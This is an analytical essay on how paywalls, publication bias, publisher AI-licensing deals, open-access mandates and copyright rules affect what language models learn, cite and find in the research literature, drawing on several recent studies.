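Related knowledge can make a belief more stable. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly all 30 times. After they added misleading material to the prompt, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. In a later test, a reasoning model's accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points on facts whose surrounding details it could also recall well, and by 22.6 points on more isolated facts. A null result that appears in only one paper is likely to be an isolated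 fact.

None of these methods can replace evidence that is missing from the corpus. In the earlier example of selective publication, the published effects were almost the same for a treatment that works and one that does nothing. A model that has read about publication bias could lower its estimates for both and be roughly right on average, but it would have almost no basis for telling which one works. Real papers often contain other clues, like those that helped the forecasters in the SCORE project, and a search tool may find an unpublished trial in a regulator's files. But in the survey experiments that Franco and colleagues followed, researchers never wrote up most of the null results, so a model has no papers on them to learn from or find.

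## What models recall, cite and find when access differs

Researchers have looked for the effect of paywalls directly by comparing what models output with the literature. They have prompted models to name papers from memory, tested them on particular articles and had AI tools search for papers on a subject. Open-access work usually does better than paywalled work in these tests. But free papers also differ from paywalled ones in subject, age and fame, and most of these studies can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of access.

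### The papers models cite from memory

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for important papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and language and AI research. The models could not search the web. Naser looked up the 69,557 citations they gave in three bibliographic databases and confirmed 40,529 of them. Depending on the model, 77 to 92% of the confirmed citations were to open-access works. Naser puts the open-access share of the whole literature at 50 to 55%.

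Taken at face value, and if 52.5% of all papers are open-access, these shares mean that a model whose citations are 77% open-access cites the average open-access paper about three times as often as the average paywalled one. At 92%, the ratio is about ten to one.

However, this comparison is between famous papers and ordinary ones. The median confirmed citation was to a paper with between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the median paper in these fields has 50 to 100. If famous papers are more often free, a model that cites papers only because they are famous will seem to prefer open access. *The state of OA* found that open articles received 18% more citations than expected, although those in fully open journals received fewer. *Is the open access citation advantage real?* (Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman, 2021) reviewed 134 studies, of which 64 confirmed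 an advantage.

The right baseline for famous papers also varies by field and could be lower than 50%. According to *Equity in Orthopaedic Knowledge, Open-Access Trends Among the Top 1,000 Cited Articles*, only 27.6% of the most cited papers in orthopaedic surgery are open access. In a field like that, correcting for fame would make the models' preference for open papers look stronger.

The mix of subjects explains part of the gap. Researchers in language and AI post most of their papers online for free. Naser could not confirm 27% of the citations in that field, compared with 50% in structural engineering, so language and AI is overrepresented among the confirmed citations. Suppose the models gave equal numbers of citations in each field, and 95% of papers in language and AI are free, compared with 50% in the other three fields. Language and AI would then supply 30% of the confirmed citations,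 and the expected open share would be 64%. That is well above Naser's baseline but below the lowest figure for any model.

Age probably has the opposite effect. The confirmed papers were about 12 years old on average, and older papers are less often free, so a baseline of papers from the same years would probably have a lower free share.

Models may have picked some of the citations from lists in the prompts instead of recalling them from memory. Naser could not confirm 74% of the citations when asking for recent papers or 55% when asking for classic ones, but the overall figure was only 42%. Other prompts must have had a lower rate, most likely those in which models chose papers from a list. If so, the open-access share partly reflects which papers were on the lists. Naser's figures also leave out about 16,900 citations that matched a database record less closely. Most of these were probably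 real too, since 71 of the 75 checked were.

A fairer test would compare each cited paper with others from the same field and year that have about as many citations. Suppose 85% of a model's citations were to open papers, and 75% of the matched papers were open. The odds of being open would be 5.7 to 1 for the cited papers and 3 to 1 for the matched papers, so the model would favour open papers by a factor of 1.9. Using all papers as the baseline would give a factor of 5.1. The matched figure could still underestimate the total effect of access. If free papers attract more readers and therefore more citations, matching on citations removes that part of the effect.

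The models that made the fewest mistakes, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, also had the highest open shares. Naser suggests that training on more open papers may make a model's citations more accurate, but notes that the correlation can't establish this. The study didn't include the largest models or those that specialise in reasoning, so current leading models may behave differently.

### A preference for famous work

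In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) measured the preference for famous papers more carefully, but did not look at access. They gave GPT-4o the abstracts and basic details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had. About 43% of its 274,951 suggestions matched a real publication. Roughly 90% of these matches were among the 10% most cited papers in their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share in the papers' real reference lists.

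The gap remained when they compared the suggestions with only the most cited papers on each real list. The suggested papers had also received more attention in the news and on social media, which fits the idea that models recall a paper more easily when other sources retell its findings. Almost any list of papers from a model's memory will therefore consist mainly of famous ones, so comparing it with the literature as a whole provides little evidence about access.

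Models also recall more about famous scientists. *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100,000 physicists, counting a physicist as recognised if a model correctly profiled their research, employers and collaborators. The models recognised highly cited physicists more often. They were less likely to recognise researchers in Africa, Asia and Latin America than those in North America and Western Europe, and less likely to recognise women than men with similar citations, output and career length. Wikipedia's coverage showed no significant gender gap after the same adjustments, so Wikipedia alone is unlikely to explain the gap in the models.

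The physicist study also includes a rare test of what happens when more text about someone becomes available. Wikipedia editors created pages for 53 of the physicists after the training data for Claude 3 ended but before the data for Claude 3.5 did. A new page raised the chance of recognition by 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 37) relative to similar physicists. Some of the increase may come from news stories that also entered the training data, since people often get a Wikipedia page after winning a prize or making news. The test measures the effect of public attention rather than the effect of a paywall.

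Fame affects which papers a model recommends, even when the model has the same information about each one. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight models lists of ten computer science papers and asked for the one that best answered a question. They then swapped details such as the journal or conference, citation counts and authors' records between prominent and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The models changed their recommendation in 39% of cases and tended to switch to papers with more prestigious details. The journal or conference had the most influence. A model could therefore favour a paywalled paper in a famous journal over a free one in an obscure journal, even if it had read both.

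Using AI tools doesn't necessarily lead people to cite more famous work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared researchers' citations before and after they began writing with language models. Afterward, the researchers were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four months newer and had slightly fewer citations. Unlike GPT-4o in Algaba and colleagues' experiment, which could use only its memory, these researchers could search for and choose references themselves.

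### Recognising a paper and knowing its finding

In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess each article's journal, year, first author's institution and citation count. It named the right journal for 32.6% of the most cited articles and 2.7% of the uncited ones. GPT-4.1, a larger model, correctly identified the journal for 56.8% and 6.4%, respectively.

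The study was not about access, but it included nearly all the articles from eight large journals, which allow a rough comparison.

| Journal | Main form of access | Median citations | Journal named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Energies* | Open | 9 | 0.3% |
| *Physical Review B* | Subscription | 9 | 41.7% |
| *Frontiers in Psychology* | Open | 10 | 4.0% |
| *PLoS One* | Open | 10 | 3.5% |
| *IEEE Access* | Open | 12 | 2.9% |
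| *ACS Applied Materials and Interfaces* | Subscription | 28 | 2.5% |
| *Chemical Engineering Journal* | Subscription | 45 | 6.2% |
| *Nature Communications* | Open | 46 | 18.4% |

Open journals did not score consistently higher, and the highest score was for a subscription journal, *Physical Review B*. The model was probably guessing from the subject, since it named either *Physical Review B* or the related *Physical Review Letters* for about 91% of the articles from *Physical Review B*. Guessing this way is much harder for *PLoS One*, which publishes research from every field. A less likely explanation for the high score is that physicists post free copies of many papers on arXiv.

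A model may also have learned from an article whose journal it can't name. *EconCausal* (2025) tested 19 models on 68 economics and finance papers, giving them only the setting, the supposed cause and the outcome. Models with private weights correctly gave the title, an author and the journal in 22.7% of cases, and open-weight models did so in 0.6%. But identifying a paper had no consistent link with correctly stating the direction of the effect it reported. A model may have learned a finding from a news story, or from the paper itself without retaining the title.

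A model can also report recalling a paper without knowing what it found. When Holtdirk and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 social science papers, it reported recalling 14 but did not estimate the size of the main effect to within 0.2 standard deviations for any of them. The papers a model can name are therefore a poor guide to what it believes about their subjects.

### Neanderthals from the 1960s

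Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, studied the content of a model's answers instead of its references. They had GPT-3.5 write 200 descriptions of a day in the life of a Neanderthal, and in half of the prompts they told it that it was an expert. They also collected 2,063 abstracts of scholarly works on Neanderthals published from 1923 to 2023. They used a separate program to convert each text into 512 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and then measured the average distance between the model's descriptions and the abstracts from each year.

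The average of the 20 closest years was in the early 1960s. Images from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time, were closest to abstracts from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Many of the images showed stooped, hairy figures that resembled drawings from the early twentieth century, but some also showed glass vessels and metal tools, which Neanderthals did not have.

These dates are less precise than they look, because averaging the 20 closest years pulls them towards the middle of the century the method covers. If a description resembled no period in particular, its 20 closest years would be scattered evenly between 1923 and 2023, and their average would be 1973. Even if the closest years were the 20 most recent, the average would be only about 2013. The date for the images is later than a random scatter would produce. The early 1960s date is earlier, but a simple story about caves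 and hunting may resemble old abstracts because both are general. Of the descriptions from the ordinary prompt, 82% fit none of the specific research topics that the researchers had identified.

Magnani and Clindaniel suggest that limited access to modern scholarship could make a model's output more old-fashioned. When they tried to collect full texts themselves, they could download only 378, most of them from 1927 or earlier, partly because US copyright on works from those years had expired. But they did not compare models with different access to the literature, and GPT-3.5 could have learned old-fashioned ideas from popular books, old encyclopedias or films. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

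### Searching with and without a library login

AI tools that search for papers face different obstacles from a model that answers from memory. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested such search tools on articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a systematic review that found 102 such articles, so the researchers could count the ones each tool missed. Eighteen of the articles discussed the plume in some depth, and the other 84 mentioned it only in passing.

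The researchers gave five tools the same instructions, then repeated the search with two of them after logging in through the University of Manchester's library. Codex and Claude Code are agents that run on a user's computer and can use its browser. The other tools run on their developers' websites.

| Tool | Found in the first search | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 42 of 102 | 82 |
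| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | – |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's website | 7 | – |

The five tools together found 57 articles in their first searches. Gemini reported finding 35 but named only 16, so it may have found more than its score suggests. The tools also missed many of the most relevant articles, finding between 4 and 12 of the 18 that discussed the plume in depth.

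The login almost doubled Codex's total and multiplied Claude Code's by more than five. Most of the gain came from journals hosted by the publisher Wiley. Out of 62 articles in those journals, Codex's count rose from 21 to 53 and Claude Code's from 12 to 53. Because the model and the prompt stayed the same, this is much stronger evidence about access than any comparison between open and paywalled papers.

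Paywalls were only one obstacle. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which the site did not block, found 8. Google Scholar also interrupted both agents. Logging in got the agents past the paywalls and some of these other blocks, so Al Kalbani and colleagues could not measure the effect of each separately.

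Other articles were online but not in a form the tools could search. Wiley provides articles published in the magazine *Weather* before about 2005 only as scanned images, and a text search can't find a phrase in an image. The five tools found only 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from that period, compared with 7 of the 11 from other journals.

Some search engines also cover only part of each article. Web of Science, which requires a subscription, searches titles, abstracts and keywords, while Google Scholar searches full texts. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science and 183 in Google Scholar.

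Access to full texts was unusually important for this task because most of the articles mention the phrase only in passing, and it may not appear in their abstracts. Full-text access should matter less when searching for trials of a particular drug, since the drug's name is usually in the title or abstract. The researchers also studied only one topic and ran each search once, so some of the differences between tools could be due to chance.

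Even so, the gain was much larger than the small improvement Polzak and colleagues found when they gave most of the best models full papers instead of abstracts. The two tests measured different things, but they suggest that a paywall may do more harm by keeping a tool from finding a study than by limiting it to the abstract.

Tools with full access to the literature could still misinterpret it. When three of them received all 102 articles as files, they recognised the 18 that discussed the plume in depth. But they also put 40 to 79% of the articles that only mentioned it in passing in that group, which makes the literature on the plume look much larger than it is. In a written summary, one tool described the plume as warm and moist. Several of the articles contain the same mistake, but the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. Another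 tool reported "absolute consensus", despite instructions not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one.

Smaller-scale evidence also suggests that AI tools miss paywalled work. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists assessed an AI-written review on cross-education, the gain in strength that can occur in one limb when a person trains the other. They found that the model had used mostly open-access articles and almost nothing from subscription journals.

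*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) tested a pair of models that read abstracts and chose studies for a systematic review. The models wrongly rejected 30 of 55 paywalled papers but only 2 of 16 open ones, even though they had the abstract in every case. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference. The models may have learned more about the open papers in training, but the two groups may also have differed in age or in how clearly the abstracts described the studies. The researchers also warn that they may have missed free copies of some of the paywalled papers.

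### The "missing middle"

Mya Poe and Dylan Dryer, two writing researchers, argued in the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) that literature reviews written with AI cite a few classics from the 1980s and early 1990s and many papers from the last few years, but little in between. Academica's *Gen AI’s production of “missing-middle” literature reviews harms research* says they attribute this gap to the tools being unable to access many papers from the 1990s to the early 2020s.

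The Spanish plume study supports the second half of this pattern. In the first searches, the five tools together found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards and 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. They found two of the four articles from before 1995, but four is too few to show whether the tools find older classics more often than articles from the middle period. Codex found none of those four without the login.

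Such a gap could affect beliefs if researchers have changed their minds. Suppose that 60 articles from 1995 to 2019 and 20 newer ones support a claim, while 40 from each period oppose it. The odds in the full literature are 80 to 80. At the study's rates of discovery, a tool would find about 44 supporting articles and 50 opposing ones, giving a selection ratio of 0.88, which tilts against the claim. That tilt might be helpful, because newer studies are often better, but the tool's user would not see how much of the earlier evidence supported the claim.

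Access explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. After the login, Codex found similar shares of the articles from before 2000 (72%) and from 2020 onwards (74%), but Claude Code still found only 39% of the older group and 93% of the newer one. Even with all 102 articles available, NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from files a user uploads, wrote a summary that cited the oldest and newest articles more often than those in between.

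### The missing experiment

Researchers can use library logins to test how access changes what a tool finds, but no published test appears to show whether a paywall changes what a model believes. To find out, researchers would need pairs of papers that reach opposite conclusions on the same question, one free to read and the other paywalled. The papers in each pair should be similar in age, citations, sample size and journal prestige. Researchers would then ask a model the question in several neutral wordings, without letting it search, and measure how much probability it puts on each paper's answer.

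In half of the pairs, the open paper should be the one with the positive result. Otherwise, a model that tends to say yes could seem to favour open papers. Suppose a model answers yes 70% of the time regardless of access. In 200 pairs, it would on average agree with the open paper in 70 of the 100 cases where that paper is positive and in 30 of the 100 where it is negative. The total is 100, or half of the pairs, so the tendency to say yes cancels out. By chance, the total would usually fall between 87 and 113, so a total of 120 would be good evidence that access matters.

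A paywalled paper's conclusion can still reach the model through its abstract, a preprint or a news story. Researchers would therefore have to exclude paywalled papers with free copies elsewhere and match the pairs on how often other websites mention them. They could also ask about details that appear only in the full text. Suppose a model recalls 30% of the facts in open papers' abstracts and 28% of those in paywalled papers' abstracts, but 12% and 4% of the facts found only in the full texts. The open papers' advantage is 2 percentage points for abstracts and 8 for full texts. The 6-point difference would reasonably estimate how much access to the full text adds, because being better known should improve recall of both kinds of fact.

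Training models specifically for the test would give a clearer answer. Liu and colleagues suggest adding or removing documents in a public training corpus to see how a model's knowledge changes. With publishers' permission, researchers could train two otherwise identical models and give only one of them the paywalled papers. The models would need to be fairly large, since the smallest model in Jia and Nagaraj's study of pirated books showed no measurable gain from the full texts.

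Even a strong preference for open papers might have only a small effect on beliefs. Suppose half of all papers on a claim are open, and 60% of the open papers and 50% of the paywalled ones support it. The odds that a paper in the whole literature supports the claim are 55 to 45, or 1.22 to 1. If each open paper has five times as much influence on the model as a paywalled one, the odds become 1.4 to 1, a selection ratio of only 1.15. If the model learned nothing from the paywalled papers, the odds would rise only to 1.5 to 1.

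## Widening access through open publishing, publisher deals and copyright rules

An AI developer that wants to use paywalled research legally can pay publishers for it, or wait for authors and funders to make it free. Publishers can permit developers to train on their articles, which can change what a model recalls, or to look them up with a search tool while answering a question, which changes only that answer. The database company EBSCO offers publishers both options. According to EBSCO's *Bring Publisher Content Into AI Workflows*, the operator of an AI system pays each time the system looks up an article, and may not store the text or train on it. Training requires a separately negotiated licence.

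Besides being cheaper, looking an article up makes it easier to catch retractions. A tool that fetches a retracted paper from the journal's website should also get the retraction label, which is missing from any copy sold for training before the retraction. Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker*, a list of publishers' deals, notes that the deals have no standard terms and that it is unclear how retractions would reach a trained model.

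Neither permission gives models access to unpublished studies, so the selection ratio for publication stays the same. Wider access can change the ratios for access and collection, but if those are already close to 1, a model will learn more without becoming less biased.

### Selling articles for training

The best-known training deal is between Microsoft and Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher owned by the British company Informa. According to The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research*, Microsoft gets non-exclusive access, and Informa gets more than $10 million initially and undisclosed payments over the next three years. Taylor & Francis told the magazine it was protecting limits on word-for-word reproduction. Informa described the purpose only as improving the "relevance and performance of AI systems", but Bloomberg Law's *Academic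 Publishers Sign AI Deals as US Cuts Research Grants* (2025) describes it as training language models. The deal also covers a citation tool and research assistant software, according to AIhub's *An academic publisher has struck an AI data deal with Microsoft* (2024).

After a second deal, Informa expected to make more than $75 million (about £58 million) from AI partnerships in 2024, according to The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis set to make £58m from AI in 2024*. That is about 9% of Taylor & Francis's 2025 revenue, which Clarke & Esposito's *Separation* (2026) puts at £670 million. HKUST Library's *Tracking the Licensing of Scholarly Content to AI* reports that Wiley has also licensed work as training data. The full extent of such sales is unknown. Logue's *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (2026) counted more than 90 public deals by June 2026, but these cover all kinds of professional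 information. Roger Schonfeld of Ithaka S+R thinks several academic deals remain secret, according to Digital Scholarship's *Publishers are Selling Papers to Train AIs*.

Training licences could reduce the bias that comes from reading only abstracts. In the earlier example of a paywall that left abstracts visible, 90% of positive findings and 70% of null ones were visible, a ratio of about 1.3. If a developer licenses half of the closed papers, regardless of their results, those shares rise to 95% and 85%, and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

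The effect on recall is harder to predict, because a licence may add only one copy of a paper. If research papers are like the pirated books that Jia and Nagaraj studied, recall will improve most for papers that are little discussed.

Many authors object to these deals. Taylor & Francis authors complained that they had no notice, no way to opt out and no extra payment. Ruth Clemens, a lecturer at Leiden University, thought publishers had kept quiet on purpose, according to Times Higher Education's *Academic backlash as publisher lets Microsoft train AI on papers*. Taylor & Francis replied that authors would receive royalties under their contracts, but journal authors, unlike book authors, don't usually get royalties. Authors may also have already agreed to the sale when they signed their contracts. *From Course Packs to AI* (Kohn and McKinnon, 2026) found that some publishing agreements allow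 the use of articles in AI products without asking or notifying the author.

Publishers worry that AI will use their work without paying for it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) compares their situation to the music industry's after Napster, when people listened to more music than ever but record sales collapsed. The panel at an August 2026 forum, described in CHORUS's *What Can You Expect from Licensing to AI Systems?* (2026), also discussed credit for authors and relations with the libraries that subscribe to journals.

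Paywalled text can be legally simpler to use than free text. Pollock and Michael (2024) point out in *How much content can AI legally exploit?* that a publisher that owns the copyright can sell permission to use the text. The most common open licence, CC BY, allows any reuse that credits the author, but AI models don't normally record which source a piece of information came from, which makes that credit hard to give.

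### Selling articles for search

The largest recent deals seem to be for search. On October 6, 2026, six publishers, including Sage, the BMJ Group and China's Wanfang Data, announced they would share more than 20 million papers with Redpine, a Swedish start-up that gives AI companies access to non-public data. Redpine will pay publishers and authors for each use, according to Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026).

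Elsevier has built a research tool called LeapSpace. In a September 2026 press release, *Elsevier LeapSpace Sets a New Standard for Research-Grade AI*, the company reported that LeapSpace had the full text of 42% of all research articles published since 2021. Some of the text comes from other publishers, such as the JAMA Network. AIP Publishing (2026) agreed in November to add its physics research. The 42% presumably includes many open-access papers, so it is unclear how much of the text is paywalled.

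Elsevier also reported that LeapSpace's full texts account for 56% of recent citations. If both figures describe the same articles, the average article in the collection has about 1.8 times as many citations as the average article outside it, or (56/42) / (44/58). That could strengthen models' existing preference for famous papers. Elsevier also has a conflict of interest, since LeapSpace ranks Elsevier's articles against its competitors'. Elsevier has appointed an independent advisory board, partly to keep the ranking neutral between publishers.

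Other services connect publishers to AI tools that people already use. Wiley's AI Gateway is open to any publisher, and Sage and the American Society for Microbiology plan to join. *Silverchair launches multi-publisher MCP pilot, expanding access to research from independent publishers* (Hansen, 2026) describes a similar service in which publishers keep their own access rules.

The library-login test suggests that such access could help AI tools find many more articles. But Wiley also promises, in UKSG's *Wiley launches interoperable platform to power scientific discovery*, that peer-reviewed content will "eliminate hallucinations and bias", which it cannot do if the papers are biased. For example, a tool with every published antidepressant trial would still lack the 22 that were never published.

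Payment per use might introduce its own bias. A developer that pays for each article has a reason to open only a few per question and rely on free abstracts for the rest. If its tool picks the most cited articles, it could leave null results unread even though the licence covers them.

### When coverage depends on who sells

A publisher deal can give a model more papers but a less balanced set. Suppose there are 200 papers on a claim, and 100 of them support it. Half of the 200 are open and evenly split, so a model that reads only those has 50 supporting papers and 50 others. Two publishers have 50 paywalled papers each, of which 30 support the claim at the first publisher and 20 at the second. If the first sells its papers and the second refuses, the model has 80 supporting papers and 70 others, a selection ratio of 1.14. If both sell, the split is even again.

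Publishers could differ like this because some prefer striking results, or because they publish work from different countries. They may refuse a deal for reasons unrelated to the findings they publish. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What Publishing Leaders Say About AI When They're Not on Panels* (2026) describes a physics publisher that had no policy for judging such offers and turned down a buyer that would not reveal its name or what it wanted the articles for. If small publishers are generally less prepared to negotiate, licensed collections will contain too little of their work.

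Coverage also depends on which developers can pay. Two models could give different answers about a drug because only one company paid for access to the relevant journals. Publishers are also unlikely to sell articles to developers that publish their training data, such as the Allen Institute, because those developers would be giving the articles away.

### Open-access mandates

Funders can require researchers to make their papers free to read. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, requires researchers it funds to put the accepted manuscript of any paper accepted by a journal on or after July 1, 2025 in PubMed Central, a free government archive. The manuscript becomes available there as soon as the journal publishes the article. The earlier rule allowed a delay of up to 12 months.

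A mandate should bring the access ratio closer to 1 among the papers it covers, because authors can no longer make their exciting results free to read and leave the dull ones behind a paywall. It can also make one funder's papers more accessible than another's. If every NIH-funded trial of a drug is free to read but only half of the company-funded ones are, a crawler will collect a larger share of the NIH trials. This biases the corpus if the two groups of trials reach different conclusions.

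For training, the new rule mainly makes manuscripts available sooner. A crawler that arrives two years after publication would have found the manuscript under the old rule too. The new rule also doesn't open papers that are already published, most of which would stay closed even if every funder adopted the NIH's rule.

The NIH has also proposed limiting the publication fees that researchers can pay from its grants. In a May 2026 analysis, Pollock and Heather Staines wrote that this was still a proposal, with five options that included a cap for each paper and a complete ban. Researchers had been budgeting an average of $2,565 to $3,647 per publication. Even under a ban, authors could meet the access rule by depositing their manuscripts, but fewer might pay for open-access publication, which often comes with a licence that allows reuse.

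### Corpora with open licences only

A paper that is free to read may not be free to reuse. Pollock and Michael found that just under half of journal articles from 2023 had no open licence, or none listed in the index they used. Just under 28% had a CC BY licence. The other 22% or so had more restrictive open licences, which forbid commercial use (13%) or adapted versions (9%).

Some developers collect only text that anyone may reuse. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 2 trillion tokens. Its main set of research papers came from searching OpenAlex for documents in the public domain or under CC BY or CC BY-SA, which is similar but requires adapted versions to carry the same terms. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an English collection that follows the same rule for papers. Going by the 2023 figures, this rule admits a little over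 a quarter of all articles and excludes more than two in five of those with an open licence. It may also exclude manuscripts that are in PubMed Central only because of the NIH mandate.

The science section of Common Corpus has 19.2 million documents and 281 billion tokens, less than a third of the 972 billion tokens of academic PDFs available for Olmo 3. Its arXiv section has 7.2 billion tokens, compared with 21.4 billion for Olmo 3. The two projects count tokens differently, so these comparisons are rough. Nearly 85% of the science documents are in English.

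The strict rule also favours old text, because copyright eventually expires. Books and newspapers from cultural archives, most of them at least 80 years old, supply 886 billion tokens, about three times as many as science. Training on the whole collection could therefore expose a model to a lot of outdated medicine. Developers can reduce this problem by leaving those texts out, since most documents come with a date and a source.

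The collection does add papers that ordinary web crawls miss. Langlais and colleagues note that crawls mostly pick up pages such as abstracts, whereas their collection includes full PDFs. Their models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, performed about as well as others of similar size on tests of grammar and everyday reasoning in many languages. Those tests don't measure knowledge of research. They also acknowledge that the collection is currently large enough only for small models.

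It is unknown whether the licence rule favours particular findings. For example, if drug companies are more likely than other researchers to choose licences that forbid commercial reuse, the rule would remove a larger share of their trials.

### What copyright law allows

Whether a developer needs a licence depends on the country. In the United States, the main question is whether training counts as "fair use", which allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in a case against Anthropic that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*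 (2026). The first payments were expected in the week of November 23, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

The settlement covers books, not journal articles, and does not bind other courts. If other judges follow Alsup, developers would still have to get their copies legally, so publishers could continue to charge for access even if they couldn't forbid training. But Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta in a similar case the same month as Alsup's ruling, warned that training without permission would often be illegal because it would harm the market for the originals. Earlier that year, another judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool. Ross's tool was not a generative model, but the ruling could matter for AI tools that compete with publishers' own.

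The European Union has no general fair use rule, but a 2019 directive contains two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Under the first, research organisations may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and publishers can't forbid it. Under the second, anyone else, including a company, may copy works for mining unless the owner has opted out. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs. An opt-out therefore keeps works out of a training corpus, as a crawler block does.

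The exceptions may not cover text that a model can reproduce. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. Getty Images, the photo agency that brought the case, had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK.

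The UK's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research by people with lawful access to the material. In December 2024, the government proposed extending it to commercial developers unless copyright owners opted out, but Parliament left this out of its 2025 data law. A British university can therefore analyse the journals it subscribes to for non-commercial research, while a company training a commercial model in the UK would generally need a licence.

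### Extracting facts without the wording

Copyright protects how an author expresses a fact, not the fact itself. In *Project Alexandria*, Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues (2025) propose using this distinction to make the facts in paywalled papers freely available. They argue that everyone has a right to share in scientific progress and that access is very unequal. In 2008, Harvard had 98,900 subscriptions, while the best-funded research library in India had 10,600.

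In their method, a program splits a paper into passages of about 200 to 500 tokens. A language model then lists the things each passage mentions, their properties and the relationships between them, with instructions not to copy the original wording. The result is a "Knowledge Unit", which anyone could use for search or training. The researchers would then delete the original paper. They rely on Germany's text-mining exceptions, and on American rulings that allowed Google and a group of libraries to scan whole books to make them searchable.

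To test how much information survives, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro write multiple-choice questions about 4,000 abstracts and 200 longer papers. Other models answered the questions with no text, with the original text or with only the Knowledge Units. The table shows some results for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The last column is the improvement from the Knowledge Units divided by the improvement from the original text.

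| Material | No text | Original | Knowledge Units | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 42.3% | 97.2% | 93.4% | 93% |
| Physics abstracts | 34.2% | 95.3% | 93.0% | 96% |
| Medical papers | 47.0% | 94.1% | 81.8% | 74% |
| Physics papers | 49.5% | 90.7% | 83.5% | 83% |

Schuhmann and colleagues estimate that the units preserve about 95% of the factual knowledge, which fits the best results for abstracts. But abstracts are usually free already, so the longer papers matter more. On those, the three models they tested kept between 72% and 91% of the improvement.

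Schuhmann and colleagues also checked whether the units copied the original wording. On average, five-word sequences overlapped by 0.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.8% for Qwen 2.5, a small open model. When another model tried to rebuild the abstracts from Qwen's units, the overlap rose to 14%. They acknowledge that such measures are not legal tests and that a fair use defence could require expensive lawsuits. The German exceptions require lawful access to the papers, so someone would still need a subscription.

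If the method worked for every paper, it could bring the access ratio close to 1 and make details missing from abstracts available for training and search. But Schuhmann and colleagues concede that tables don't convert well, so the extraction could lose more null results than positive ones, as Olmo 3's filter against tables might. They suggest releasing tables unchanged, arguing that copyright mostly doesn't protect them.

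The method also extracts claims whether or not they are true. *Project Alexandria* takes its example from a 2007 paper that uses an unconventional theory about dark matter to explain the Moon's motion, which most scientists attribute largely to tides. The resulting Knowledge Unit records that the "Dark Matter Field Fluid Model" describes the evolution of the Earth-Moon system. Copyright law may treat that statement as a fact that anyone can share, but a model trained on it will learn one paper's disputed claim.

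## Curating what models learn from

A developer can make a lopsided corpus more balanced without access to more papers. It can give some documents more weight than others, label where text comes from, or leave out retracted papers. It can also add failed studies, if researchers make them available, or try to remove a false claim from the model after training.

### Reweighting

In the made-up example from the start, researchers ran 100 studies that split evenly, but the corpus contained 120 documents supporting the claim and 20 against it. Counting each of the 20 opposing documents six times would restore even odds. The weight of six is the product of the selection ratios, 2 × 1 × 3, so it reverses the selection rather than forcing a tie. If 80 of the 100 studies had supported the claim, the odds in the corpus would have been 24 to 1, and the same weight would have brought them back to 4 to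 1.

To choose the right weight, a curator needs to know the ratios, which usually requires a complete list of studies like the FDA's. The surviving documents must also be similar to the missing ones. In the example, the 20 documents come from only 10 of the 50 unsupportive studies. If journals mainly accepted null results from large, careful studies, the missing studies would be weaker evidence, and the extra copies would overstate the case against the claim. Any flaws in the surviving unsupportive studies would also matter more, because after reweighting each one accounts for 12 of the 240 documents, while each supportive study accounts for 6.

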